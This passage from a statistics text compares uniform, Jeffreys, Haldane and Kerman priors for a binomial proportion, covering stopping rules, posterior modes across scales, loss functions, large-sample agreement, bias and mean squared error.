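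Bernardo accepts that someone's real beliefs about p should not depend on the design of the experiment. He replies that a reference prior is a standard for a particular kind of experiment, not a description of anyone's beliefs. Scientists can agree on it and compare its posterior with the one from their own prior. He adds that the likelihood principle applies once the data are in, whereas the reference prior comes from the design, before there are any data. Scientists normally have to report their design anyway.

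This answers the charge of inconsistency, but a prior that changes with the stopping plan can't represent what someone knows about the survival of premature babies, since a hospital's decision about when to stop counting doesn't affect their chances. Jeffreys himself seems to have come to see such priors less as unique representations of ignorance and more as conventions, as Kass and Wasserman (1996) describe in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*.

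Frequentists can't easily object that the Jeffreys prior depends on the stopping plan, because their own criteria depend on it too. The sample proportion is unbiased when the number of trials is fixed, but not when the researcher waits for the seventh success. If that success comes on the tenth trial, the unbiased estimate is (7−1)/(10−1) = 0.667. The maximum likelihood estimate is 0.700 under either plan, but its bias differs between them.

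### The Haldane prior and Jaynes's argument

The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, comes from a flat density on the log-odds scale. The derivative of log(p/(1−p)) is 1/(p(1−p)), so a flat density in the log-odds becomes a density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)) in p. This derivation justifies the prior only if there is a reason to choose the log-odds over every other scale.

E. T. Jaynes offered one in 1968. He imagined a large population of people, each with a definite opinion about the probability of success. They have read different newspapers, so their opinions vary. Everyone then receives the same new piece of evidence. If the evidence is a times as likely when the trial will succeed as when it will fail, Bayes' theorem changes an opinion p into

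p′ = ap / (1 − p + ap)

This multiplies each person's odds by a, which adds log a to their log-odds. For example, with a = 3, people at 0.1 move to 0.25 and people at 0.5 move to 0.75.

Jaynes defined complete ignorance as a state in which such evidence leaves the population's distribution of opinions unchanged. Individuals change their opinions, but the number of people in any given range stays the same. In the example, everyone who was between 0.1 and 0.5 ends up between 0.25 and 0.75, so the two ranges must have had equal shares before the evidence. Under the uniform prior the shares are 0.4 and 0.5. On the log-odds scale both ranges have length 2.20, so a density that is flat on that scale gives them equal weight. The same must hold for every a, and only a flat density on an infinite line is unchanged by every shift.

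Jaynes also had in mind a chemist who knows nothing about a compound, finds that one small sample dissolves in water, and concludes at once that other samples will too. The rule of succession gives only a 2/3 probability that the next sample will dissolve. Under the Haldane prior, a single success makes further successes practically certain.

Jaynes's argument is weak where it moves from opinions to chances. The people in his population have opinions about whether a single trial will succeed, and the evidence concerns that trial. In an estimation problem, the unknown p is a fixed chance that governs a whole series of trials. Data from the series change the distribution for p through the likelihood p^x (1−p)^(n−x), which does not shift every value of the log-odds by the same amount, so it is unclear why a prior for p should have the symmetry that Jaynes required of the population's opinions.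 No real population could have that symmetry, because a finite number of people can't be spread evenly over an infinite line.

The extension to more than two outcomes has raised further doubt because it gives priors for the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution that conflict with widely accepted ones. Consonni and colleagues consider a related condition, that only the model's mathematical form may influence the prior, a very strong requirement. The chemist's example has the same difficulty. One sample is convincing because chemists already know that samples of a pure compound behave alike, which isn't true of voters or patients.

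Someone who starts from the Haldane prior and sees one success and one failure gets a Beta(1, 1) posterior, which is the uniform prior. Jaynes therefore limited the Haldane prior to people who don't know whether both results are possible, and concluded that the uniform prior suits people who do. The choice then depends on what people know about the trials, and for most surveys and medical studies they know beforehand that both results can occur.

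### When an improper prior gives a usable posterior

The area under the Haldane density 1/(p(1−p)) between ε and 1−ε is 2 log((1−ε)/ε). This area is 9.2 for ε = 0.01 and 18.4 for ε = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the prior is improper.

Bayes' theorem doesn't strictly apply to an improper prior, but Berger and colleagues justify using one with an argument based on limits. If the prior is cut off near 0 and 1, its area is finite and the posterior can be calculated in the normal way. As the cut-off points move outward, these posteriors approach the one calculated directly from the improper prior, provided that posterior is proper. With the Haldane prior and 7 successes in 10 trials, the limit is Beta(7, 3), and the exact cut-off hardly matters.

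With 10 successes in 10 trials, the Haldane prior doesn't give a proper posterior, because there are no failures. The posterior density is proportional to p⁹/(1−p), and the area under it near p = 1 is infinite. Cutting the prior off near 0 and 1 makes the area finite, but the result then depends on the cut-off. If the prior stops at 0.001 and 0.999, the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.99 is 54%. If it stops at 0.000001 and 0.999999, the probability is 83%. The data can't remove this dependence, because 10 successes provide very little evidence about whether p is 0.999 or 0.999999.

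Brümmer follows Jaynes's advice for such cases, doing the whole calculation with a Beta(a, a) prior and letting a shrink to zero only at the end. After n successes and no failures, the predicted probability of another success is (n+a)/(n+2a), which approaches 1 as a shrinks to zero. When a is tiny, nearly all of the prior probability is very close to p = 0 or p = 1, with half at each end. One success practically rules out the lower end, so nearly all of the posterior probability is close to p = 1. One success and one failure rule out both ends, and the small amount of prior probability in between then determines the posterior.

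### Predicting a whole sequence

People can also compare priors by the probabilities they give to results before any data arrive. The uniform prior gives every count in n trials a probability of 1/(n+1). Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability of x successes is

C(2x, x)/4^x × C(2(n−x), n−x)/4^(n−x)

For 100 successes in 100 trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.056, nearly six times the 0.0099 that the uniform prior gives every count. For 50 successes, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.0063. The uniform prior gives a higher probability than the Jeffreys prior to every count from 12 to 88, and a lower probability to the rest. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the probability is 0.091 under the uniform prior and 0.065 under the Jeffreys prior.

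Researchers in data compression and machine learning arrived at the same comparison from forecasting. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible results before seeing each one, then loses −log q, where q is the probability given to the result that occurs. The total loss is minus the logarithm of the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence. With logarithms to base 2, this is also approximately the number of bits needed to store the sequence with a code built from those forecasts. The regret is the forecaster's loss minus the loss from the best constant forecast, x/n, which is known only at the end. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, note that regret is closely related to redundancy, the extra length of such a code.

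The uniform prior gives the forecast (x+1)/(n+2), the rule of succession. The Jeffreys prior gives (x+1/2)/(n+1), known in this field as the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator. Hutter (2013) lists the same pseudo-counts of 1/2 under Jeffreys, Bernardo and two principles based on short descriptions of data. These justifications are not fully independent, because the expected information that Bernardo maximizes is also the average extra loss of a forecaster who has the prior but doesn't know p.

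For the uniform prior, the regret is

log(n+1) + log[C(n, x) (x/n)^x (1−x/n)^(n−x)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability of x successes when p equals x/n. It can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't be positive and the regret is at most log(n+1). *Lecture 6 Scribe Notes*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, prove the bound this way. The regret reaches log(n+1) when every trial has the same outcome, because the best constant forecast then gives the sequence a probability of 1. For the Jeffreys prior, *kt estimator* (2015) reports an upper bound of ½ log₂ n + 1.

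For 100 trials, the regrets in bits are as follows.

| Result | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 successes | 6.66 | 4.15 |
| 50 successes | 3.01 | 3.65 |

The uniform prior divides its probability equally among the 101 counts. Its regret is small for a count of 50, because even the best constant forecast gives that count a probability of only 0.08, but far larger for a count of 100. The Jeffreys prior moves probability from the middle to the ends, which makes the regret nearly equal everywhere. Its largest regret is approximately ½ log(πn), compared with log(n+1) for the uniform prior. The ratio is 0.62 for 100 trials and 0.54 for a million, and it approaches one half as n grows.

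This is a good reason to use the Jeffreys prior for compressing files, where long runs of identical symbols are common and the coder may know nothing about the source. It is a weaker reason for a pollster who expects a close election, since the uniform prior predicts better for most counts in the middle. The Haldane prior is unsuitable for this task because it makes the second result certain to match the first, which gives any sequence containing both results an infinite loss.

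Each of the three priors meets one requirement at the expense of others.

| Prior | Requirement that produces it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Every count of successes is equally likely, for any number of trials | A rule that gives the same prior on every scale; low regret when all trials agree |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, for a fixed number of trials | A single prior for all stopping plans; equal probabilities for all counts |
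| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | Flat density in the log-odds, which stays the same when all log-odds shift equally | A finite total probability; a proper posterior before the data include both a success and a failure |

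## When a uniform prior gives the sample proportion

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate of a proportion exactly equals the usual frequentist estimate, the sample proportion x/n, in two cases. The posterior mode equals x/n if the density is on the scale of p, and x/n is also the best estimate under a loss function that penalizes errors more heavily when p is near 0 or 1. In large samples the posterior mean and median are also close to x/n, but that is true of almost any fixed prior.

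### The posterior mode

The uniform prior has density 1 for every p between 0 and 1, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior density is the likelihood multiplied by a positive number that doesn't depend on p. Multiplying by this number doesn't move the peak, so the posterior mode is the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the sample proportion x/n.

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the likelihood is 120p⁷(1−p)³ and the area under it is 1/11. With a uniform prior, the posterior density is therefore 11 times as high, 1,320p⁷(1−p)³, and both curves peak at 0.700. With no successes, both are multiples of (1−p)ⁿ, which falls as p increases from 0, so the mode is 0. If every trial succeeds, the mode is 1. The argument also applies to data other than counts. *Bayes Procedures*, a textbook chapter on large-sample theory, states that the posterior mode equals the maximum likelihood estimate for uniform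 prior densities in general.

The uniform prior is the only smooth prior whose posterior peaks at the sample proportion x/n for every x and n. The slope of the log-posterior is the slope of the log-prior plus the slope of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood has zero slope at x/n, so the posterior can peak there only if the log-prior also has zero slope there. Since this must hold for every fraction between 0 and 1, the prior must be flat.

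StatProofBook, an online collection of proofs, shows that the posterior mode for a Beta(a, b) prior is (a+x−1)/(a+b+n−2) when a+x and b+n−x are both above 1. With 7 successes in 10 trials, the mode is 6.5/9 = 0.722 under the Jeffreys prior and 6/8 = 0.750 under the Haldane prior. The Haldane prior's mode is therefore further from x/n than the Jeffreys prior's, even though its posterior mean is exactly x/n.

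Which prior "gives the frequentist answer" therefore depends on how the posterior is summarized. Zhu and Lu (2004), in *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family*, suggest a classroom test that counts a prior as non-informative if its posterior mean equals the maximum likelihood estimate. The uniform prior fails this test, and the closest match is a Beta(ε, ε) prior with a tiny ε, which puts almost all its probability near 0 and 1. They call the test naive and note that it depends on using the mean. If the mode is used instead, the uniform prior passes and the Jeffreys and Haldane priors fail.

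The mode is the best estimate only under all-or-nothing loss, in the limit where the tolerance for error shrinks to zero. *Solutions to the Exercises of Section 1.8*, a set of worked answers in decision theory, proves that for a fixed tolerance c, the best estimate is the midpoint of the interval of width 2c with the most posterior probability. For 7 successes in 10 trials and a uniform prior, this midpoint is 0.694 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 0.674 for 0.2.

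### The mode depends on the scale

A density is probability per unit of length, so its height depends on the scale. Converting a density in p to another scale φ multiplies it by |dp/dφ|. This keeps the probability of every range the same but can move the peak.

On the log-odds scale φ, dp/dφ is p(1−p). Multiplying the uniform-prior posterior by this factor gives a density proportional to p^(x+1) (1−p)^(n−x+1), which peaks at p = (x+1)/(n+2). This peak is closer to one half than the sample proportion x/n is, because a given step in log-odds covers more of the range of p near the middle. A step of 0.01 covers 0.0025 in p at p = 0.5 but only 0.0009 at p = 0.9.

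The table shows the same conversion for other scales. Every row has the same prior, uniform in p, and the same posterior.

| Scale | Density on that scale, up to a constant | Value of p at the peak | 7 successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | p^x (1−p)^(n−x) | x/n | 0.700 |
| Fisher's angle θ (the arcsine scale) | p^(x+1/2) (1−p)^(n−x+1/2) | (x+1/2)/(n+1) | 0.682 |
| Log-odds | p^(x+1) (1−p)^(n−x+1) | (x+1)/(n+2) | 0.667 |
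| Odds for, p/(1−p) | p^x (1−p)^(n−x+2) | x/(n+2) | 0.583 |
| Odds against, (1−p)/p | p^(x+2) (1−p)^(n−x) | (x+2)/(n+2) | 0.750 |

Two people with the same prior and data can thus report 0.583 and 0.750, because one found the mode using the odds for success and the other using the odds against. *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators* (Druilhet and Marin, 2007) gives an extreme case with one success in one trial. Converted back to a proportion, the mode is 1 on the scale of p, 2/3 in log-odds and 1/3 in odds, so the odds scale gives an estimate below one half even though the only trial was a success.

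Software users can get a different posterior mode depending on how they write the model, without noticing. In a case study for Stan, a program that fits Bayesian models, Bob Carpenter simulated ten trials and got 4 successes. With a uniform prior on p, Stan put the mode at 0.400 when he wrote the model in terms of p and at 0.417 when he used log-odds. The posterior mean of p was 0.42 both times. Carpenter concludes that posterior modes are "mere side effects of parameterizations".

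He also ran the log-odds version without the factor p(1−p), which brought the mode back to 0.400 but changed the posterior mean to 0.40. He calls this posterior wrong, and it is for a uniform prior in p, but it is correct for a flat prior in log-odds (the Haldane prior), which is why its mean is exactly 4/10.

Unlike the posterior mode, the maximum likelihood estimate corresponds to the same proportion on any scale. The likelihood at a given value of p is the probability of the data, which is the same whether the value is written as p = 0.7 or as log-odds of 0.847. This difference supports Fisher's remark that the likeness between a maximum likelihood estimate and a posterior mode is superficial. With a uniform prior on p, the two agree on the scale of p because the factor for converting the density between scales is 1 there.

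The posterior median also does not depend on the scale, because half the probability stays on each side of it when the scale changes. For 7 successes in 10 trials, it is 0.676 on every scale in the table. The posterior mean depends on which quantity is averaged. Averaging p gives 0.667 however the software stores p, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.681.

Druilhet and Marin propose a mode that doesn't depend on the scale. They divide the posterior density by the Jeffreys density and take the peak of the ratio. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, |dp/dφ|, so the ratio stays the same. Under the uniform prior, this mode is (x+1/2)/(n+1), or 0.682 in the example, on every scale. Under the Jeffreys prior, the division cancels the prior and leaves the likelihood, so the mode is x/n, the maximum likelihood estimate. *Invariant Bayesian Estimation*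 reaches the same result from a geometric definition of distance between models.

However, this match is weak evidence for the Jeffreys prior, because Druilhet and Marin chose their definition partly to produce it. They required the new mode under a non-informative prior to equal the maximum likelihood estimate, and they took the Jeffreys prior as the non-informative prior.

### A loss function for which x/n is best

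The second exact match involves no mode. Suppose the loss from estimating a when the truth is p is

(a − p)² / (p(1−p))

This loss is squared error divided by the variance of a single trial. An error of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.01 if p is 0.5 and about 0.25 if p is 0.01. The weighting makes sense when an error of a given size matters more for rare events, as it might when estimating how often a medical device fails.

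Under the uniform prior, the expected loss is proportional to

∫ (p − a)² p^(x−1) (1−p)^(n−x−1) dp

If the data include at least one success and one failure, this is the expected squared error under a Beta(x, n−x) distribution, so the best a is the mean of that distribution, x/n.

With no successes, the integrand behaves like a²/p near p = 0, where the area under 1/p is infinite. The expected loss is therefore infinite unless a = 0, so the best estimate is 0. By the same argument, the best estimate is 1 when every trial succeeds. *Solutions to the Exercises of Section 1.8* covers all these cases, and the best estimate is x/n in each.

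*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the best estimate under the same loss for a general Beta(a, b) prior. The estimate simplifies to (a+x−1)/(a+b+n−2), which is also the formula for the posterior mode in p. Someone who objects to using the mode can therefore get the same estimate by minimizing expected loss.

The prior and the weight in the loss function enter the calculation only as a product. A uniform prior with squared error weighted by 1/(p(1−p)) therefore gives the same estimates as the Haldane prior, which is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), with ordinary squared error. The posterior mean under the Haldane prior is x/n. The two posteriors still differ, and so do the intervals and predictions based on them. When there are no successes, only the uniform prior gives a proper posterior.

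The product of the prior and the weight also explains how a Bayesian estimate can be unbiased here. Suppose the posterior mean T were unbiased under ordinary squared error and a proper prior. Then T × p, averaged over both p and the data, would have the same mean as T² and p². The mean of (T − p)² would therefore be zero, which is impossible unless the data determine p exactly. The argument also covers weighted losses if the product of the prior and the weight has a finite total, because we can then rescale it into a proper prior. For the uniform prior and the weight 1/(p(1−p)), the total is infinite, so the argument doesn't apply.

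The sample proportion also has constant frequentist risk under this loss, meaning that its average loss over repeated samples is the same for every p. Its mean squared error is p(1−p)/n, and dividing by p(1−p) leaves 1/n, or 0.1 with 10 trials. With the same number of trials, the rule (x+1)/(n+2) has an average loss of 0.069 at p = 0.5 and 0.74 at p = 0.01.

*Solutions to the Exercises of Section 2.11*, from the same set of worked answers, concludes that x/n is minimax, meaning that no other rule has a smaller worst-case average loss. Any rule with a worst case below 1/n would also have a loss below 1/n when averaged over the uniform prior. But 1/n is the smallest possible average under that prior, and x/n achieves it.

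The match is exact, but few people would choose this loss function for every problem. It hardly penalizes calling a possible event impossible. Estimating 0 when p is 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11, whereas estimating 0.1 when p is 0.001 gives a loss of 9.8. After ten trials without an accident, even an estimate of one in a million has an infinite expected loss, because the true p might be smaller still. An engineer who worries more about underestimating the risk of an accident needs a different loss function, and x/n will generally not be the best estimate under that function.

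### Where the slogan comes from

The claim that flat priors give frequentist answers is much closer to the truth for the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ, and their average is x̄. The likelihood, as a function of μ, is proportional to

exp(−n(μ − x̄)² / (2σ²))

For normally distributed data with known standard deviation σ, a flat prior for the mean over the whole number line is improper, but the posterior is a normal distribution with mean x̄ and standard deviation σ/√n. Its mode, median and mean are all x̄. The central 95% credible interval is x̄ ± 1.96σ/√n, which is also the standard 95% confidence interval. For example, if 25 measurements average 70 and σ is 10, both intervals run from 66.1 to 73.9, although they have different interpretations.

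If the prior for a normal mean is itself normal with standard deviation σ₀, the posterior mean is an average of the prior's centre, with weight 1/σ₀², and x̄, with weight n/σ². Zhu and Lu point out that it equals x̄ only in the limit as σ₀ goes to infinity and the prior becomes flat. Only the flat prior therefore passes their test for a normal mean, although the uniform prior fails it for a proportion.

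The results agree because the formula depends only on the distance between μ and x̄. The same bell curve therefore describes how x̄ varies around a fixed μ in repeated samples and how μ is distributed around the observed x̄ in the posterior. A proportion lacks this symmetry between data and parameter, since the size of a typical error depends on p. With 10 trials, the standard error of x/n is 0.158 if p is 0.5 and 0.095 if p is 0.9.

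The likelihood for a proportion is also lopsided unless x is half of n, because p can't go below 0 or above 1. This is why the mode, median and mean for 7 successes in 10 trials differ (0.700, 0.676 and 0.667). Since counts are whole numbers, there is generally no interval with exactly 95% coverage for a credible interval to match. Fisher's angle θ makes the standard error approximately constant, but θ is still bounded and the counts are still whole numbers.

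Even for a normal mean, whether the posterior mode equals the maximum likelihood estimate depends on the scale. Suppose the measurements are logarithms of a concentration, x̄ is 1 and the standard error is 0.5. The maximum likelihood estimate of e^μ is e¹ = 2.72, but the posterior density of e^μ peaks at e^0.75 = 2.12. The posterior median and the endpoints of the central interval for e^μ are just the exponentials of those for μ.

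### Why large samples bring the estimates together

For a proportion, the difference between x/n and the posterior mean under a uniform prior is

x/n − (x+1)/(n+2) = 2(x/n − 1/2) / (n+2)

For a given sample proportion, the difference shrinks like 1/n while the standard error shrinks like 1/√n, so the difference becomes small even compared with the standard error.

| Data | Sample proportion | Posterior mean, uniform prior | Standard error | Difference as a share of the standard error |
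|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 0.7000 | 0.6667 | 0.1449 | 23% |
| 70 in 100 | 0.7000 | 0.6961 | 0.0458 | 9% |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.7000 | 0.6996 | 0.0145 | 3% |

The posterior mean converges to the sample proportion more slowly when the proportion is further from one half. *Frequentist vs Noninformative Bayesian inference in the Binomial model* reports posterior means of 0.167, 0.108 and 0.101 for 1 success in 10 trials, 10 in 100 and 100 in 1,000. These differ from the sample proportion of 0.1 by 70%, 26% and 8% of the standard error.

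The Bernstein-von Mises theorem extends this from point estimates to the whole posterior. In large samples, the posterior gives every range of values nearly the same probability as a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. According to *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, results of this kind apparently go back to Laplace in 1820, and were derived again by Sergei Bernstein in 1917 and Richard von Mises in 1931.

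The reasoning has two steps. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is approximately a parabola,

log-likelihood ≈ constant − n(p − x/n)² / (2v), where v = (x/n)(1 − x/n)

so the likelihood itself is approximately a bell curve with standard deviation √(v/n). For 700 successes in 1,000 trials, nearly all of this curve lies between 0.65 and 0.75. A smooth prior hardly varies over such a short range, so it acts like a constant and cancels when the posterior is scaled to area 1. What remains is the normal mean with a flat prior, where all the summaries agree. *Bayes Procedures* uses this comparison to explain why the limit doesn't depend on the prior.

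The theorem therefore gives no special support to the uniform prior. For 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the posterior mean is 0.6998 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.7000 under the Haldane prior. The sample size needed to bring the posterior mean close to the sample proportion depends on the prior. With the Beta(45, 55) prior from the election example, the same data give a posterior mean of 745/1,100 = 0.677, 1.6 standard errors below the sample proportion. With 70,000 successes in 100,000 trials, the difference would fall to 0.17 standard errors.

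### Where the large-sample argument fails

The theorem requires the prior density to be continuous and positive around the true p. If someone's prior is uniform from 0 to 0.5 and the true p is 0.7, their posterior concentrates just below 0.5 as data accumulate, so they can never learn the true value. *Bayes Procedures* gives the example of a prior that allows only a fixed list of values. If the true value isn't on the list, the posterior can't converge to it.

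The true p must also lie strictly between 0 and 1. *The Bernstein–von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) analyzes the boundary case. If p is 0, every trial fails, and the uniform-prior posterior is proportional to (1−p)ⁿ, which for large n is close to an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. The posterior narrows like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, but the influence of the prior never disappears. After 1,000 failures the posterior mean is 0.0010 under the uniform prior and 0.0005 under the Jeffreys prior, and the ratio stays close to two however many more failures follow.

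A true p near 0 causes similar problems to a p of exactly 0 in any sample of realistic size. With 1 success in 1,000 trials, the sample proportion is 0.001 and the posterior mean under the uniform prior is about 0.002, a difference of about one standard error. The normal approximation requires many successes and many failures, and a large number of trials doesn't guarantee both.

The prior must also stay fixed as the data grow. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* discusses the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which adds √n pseudo-counts in total. For 700 successes in 1,000 trials, its posterior mean is 0.694, which is 42% of a standard error below the sample proportion. This percentage doesn't shrink as n grows, because the standard error and the gap between the estimates both fall at the rate 1/√n.

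The same notes describe how a uniform prior can fail when there are many unknowns. Suppose there are 10 billion groups, each with its own success probability, and a researcher wants to estimate the average of them. Each observation picks a group at random and records a result with a known probability that varies between groups. If every group has an independent uniform prior, the groups without data keep a posterior mean of one half. After 1,000 observations the estimate of the average is still 0.500000, even if every recorded result was a success. A frequentist can divide each recorded success by its probability of being recorded, count everything else as zero, and average over all observations. That estimate is unbiased, and its standard error shrinks like 1/√n as long as no recording probability is too close to zero.

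## The posterior mean: its pull toward one half and its accuracy

The posterior mean under the uniform prior, (x+1)/(n+2), lies between one half and the sample proportion x/n, and equals x/n only when half the trials succeed. Frequentists can also evaluate it as an estimator over repeated samples. It is biased, but for most values of p its mean squared error is smaller than that of x/n.

### The size of the bias

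The average number of successes in n trials is np, so the average value of the estimate is (np+1)/(n+2). Subtracting p gives

bias = (np+1)/(n+2) − p = (1−2p)/(n+2)

The estimate is too high on average when p is below one half and too low when p is above it. With 10 trials the bias is −0.033 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.05 it is 0.075, so the average estimate is 0.125, two and a half times the true value. With 1,000 trials the bias at p = 0.05 falls to 0.0009.

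For a general Beta(a, b) prior, the same calculation gives a bias of [a − (a+b)p]/(a+b+n). The estimate is unbiased only if this is zero for every p. Setting p = 0 shows that a must be 0, and setting p = 1 shows that b must be 0, so the Haldane prior is the only one in the Beta family that removes the bias. The Jeffreys prior roughly halves the uniform prior's bias, to −0.018 for 10 trials at p = 0.7. The Beta(45, 55) prior from the election example gives an unbiased estimate only if the true p is 0.45.

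### A flat prior can have more influence than a steep one

Zhu and Lu designed their classroom test, which compares the posterior mean with x/n, to teach students that a flat prior can be informative. Among the Beta(c, c) priors, those with smaller c pull the posterior mean less toward one half. The variance of such a prior is 1/(4(2c+1)), which is 0.083 for the uniform prior, 0.125 for the Jeffreys prior, and close to 0.25 when c is tiny. The largest possible variance for a distribution on 0 to 1 is 0.25, and only the distribution with probability 1/2 on p = 0 and 1/2 on p = 1 reaches it. The proper priors that pull least therefore put nearly all their probability very close to 0 or 1.

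For example, a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior puts more than 95% of its probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Yet after 7 successes in 10 trials, its posterior mean is 0.6996, much closer to 0.700 than the uniform prior's 0.667. The limiting two-point prior, by contrast, gives zero probability to any data that include both a success and a failure, so Bayes' theorem gives no posterior for such data. Zhu and Lu therefore call the two-point prior influential and the priors close to it uninfluential, although they represent almost the same opinion about p.

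Besides calling their test naive, they suggest reporting estimates from several priors when the choice is fairly arbitrary.

The caution is justified, because "uninformative" can also describe what a prior predicts. A prior can have little influence on the posterior mean in mixed data and still encode a very strong assumption about the proportion. Before any data, the Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives 7 successes in 10 trials a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 9.1% under the uniform prior. After one success in one trial, the posterior mean under the Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior is already 0.990.

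### Hartigan's and Kerman's alternatives

The Haldane prior also results from a search for the prior that best reproduces maximum likelihood. Hartigan (1998), in *The Maximum Likelihood Prior*, measures the error of an estimate a by the Kullback-Leibler distance, which for a single trial is

K(p, a) = p log(p/a) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−a))

If the true probability is p and a forecaster uses a, the forecaster's average extra logarithmic loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions for the data. Setting the slope of its posterior average to zero shows that the best a is the posterior mean of p. Because the divergence compares distributions for the data, it is the same whether we write the unknown as p or as log-odds. This gives a reason to average p rather than some other function of it.

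For any smooth prior, the gap between the resulting estimate and the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The maximum likelihood prior makes it shrink faster than 1/n. For counts, this is the Haldane prior, which is flat in the log-odds, and the gap is exactly zero unless all trials have the same outcome. Hartigan (1965), in *The Asymptotically Unbiased Prior Distribution*, had earlier derived a formula for the prior that minimizes bias in large samples under a given loss. With squared error in p, that formula also gives the Haldane prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)).

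These results all concern the posterior mean. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, instead wants the posterior to leave p about equally likely to be above or below the sample proportion. The median of a Beta(a, b) distribution is approximately (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3). Under a Beta(c, c) prior the posterior median is therefore approximately

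(x + c − 1/3) / (n + 2(c − 1/3))

and setting c = 1/3 makes this x/n. The approximation is good even for small counts. As long as the data include a success and a failure, the posterior probability that p exceeds x/n stays between about 0.49 and 0.51.

The same formula describes how other priors move the median. The uniform prior acts like 4/3 extra observations at one half, and the Jeffreys prior like 1/3 of an observation. The Haldane prior acts like −2/3 of an observation, so it pushes the median away from one half. With 7 successes in 10 trials, three priors each make a different posterior summary equal the sample proportion of 0.7.

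| Prior | Posterior mode | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.667 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.722 | 0.693 | 0.682 |
| Kerman, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0.700 |

The choice of prior matters more when successes are rare. After 1 success in 40 trials, the probability that p exceeds 1/40 is 0.726 under the uniform prior, 0.570 under the Jeffreys prior, 0.508 under Kerman's prior and 0.373 under the Haldane prior. A larger sample doesn't fix this if there is still only one success, because under the uniform prior the probability that p exceeds 1/n rises toward 0.736 as n grows. Kerman works on clinical trials, where a company may continue with a drug only if the posterior probability that its response rate exceeds some threshold is high enough. A prior that shifts the posterior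 in one direction can change that decision.

Kerman's prior is a sensible choice for someone who wants the posterior median to agree with the observed rate, x/n. But that agreement doesn't show that x/n is a good estimate.

### Why a proper prior always brings some bias

No proper prior outside the Beta family gives an unbiased posterior mean either, except the trivial two-point prior on 0 and 1. As the previous section showed, an unbiased posterior mean would have an average squared error of zero, so it would always have to equal p. It does under the two-point prior, because every trial has the same result and x/n is exactly p.

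For any posterior mean, the average squared error over both p and the data equals the average of p² minus the average of the squared estimate. For the uniform prior with 10 trials, the average of p² is 1/3. The 11 possible counts are equally likely, so the average of the squared estimate is the mean of (1/12)², (2/12)², ..., (11/12)², which is 0.3194. The average squared error is therefore 1/3 − 0.3194 = 0.0139.

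Unbiasedness conflicts with being a posterior mean because the two involve averages over different things. Suppose a factory makes coins whose values of p are uniformly distributed, and someone tosses each coin 10 times. For any one coin, x/n is right on average over repeated sets of tosses. But among the coins that landed heads all 10 times, the average p is 11/12, not 1, because some of them did so partly by luck. Correcting for this luck makes the estimate biased for individual coins.

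Bickel and Blackwell's *A Note on Bayes Estimates* extends the result to many other loss functions, using a correspondingly more general definition of unbiasedness. Consonni and Veronese, in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, state that the result for posterior means holds for any proper prior that has a finite mean or allows only non-negative values, which includes every proper prior for a proportion. The result does not apply to the Haldane prior, which is improper and so makes the averages in the argument infinite.

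Using a proper prior therefore means accepting some bias, which is a serious objection only if unbiasedness is worth having. The example of trials until the first success already gave a reason to doubt that it is, and MIT's notes give another. With two trials, the only unbiased estimate of p² is 1 after two successes and 0 otherwise. It is therefore 0 even after one success and one failure, although p² = 0 would mean that success is impossible. Unbiasedness also depends on the scale, since x/n is unbiased for p but (x/n)² overestimates p² by p(1−p)/n on average.

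### Comparing squared errors

Mean squared error counts both bias and variance. Adding two imaginary trials multiplies the variance of the estimate by (n/(n+2))², which is 0.69 for 10 trials. The mean squared errors are

x/n: p(1−p)/n

(x+1)/(n+2): [np(1−p) + (1−2p)²] / (n+2)²

At p = 0.7 with 10 trials, the uniform prior lowers the estimate's variance from 0.0210 to 0.0146 and adds a squared bias of 0.0011, so the mean squared error falls from 0.0210 to 0.0157. When p is near 0 or 1, the sample proportion already has little variance, and the added squared bias is larger than the reduction in variance. The table gives mean squared errors for 10 trials. Each row also applies to 1−p.

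| True p | x/n | Jeffreys mean | Uniform mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 | 0.0074 |
| 0.05 | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.0089 |
| 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0088 | 0.0107 |
| 0.30 | 0.0210 | 0.0177 | 0.0157 |
| 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.0207 | 0.0174 |
| Average over all p | 0.0167 | 0.0145 | 0.0139 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives p(1−p) = n/(8n+4), so the uniform-prior mean has the smaller error when p lies within

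1/2 ± (1/2)√((n+1)/(2n+1))

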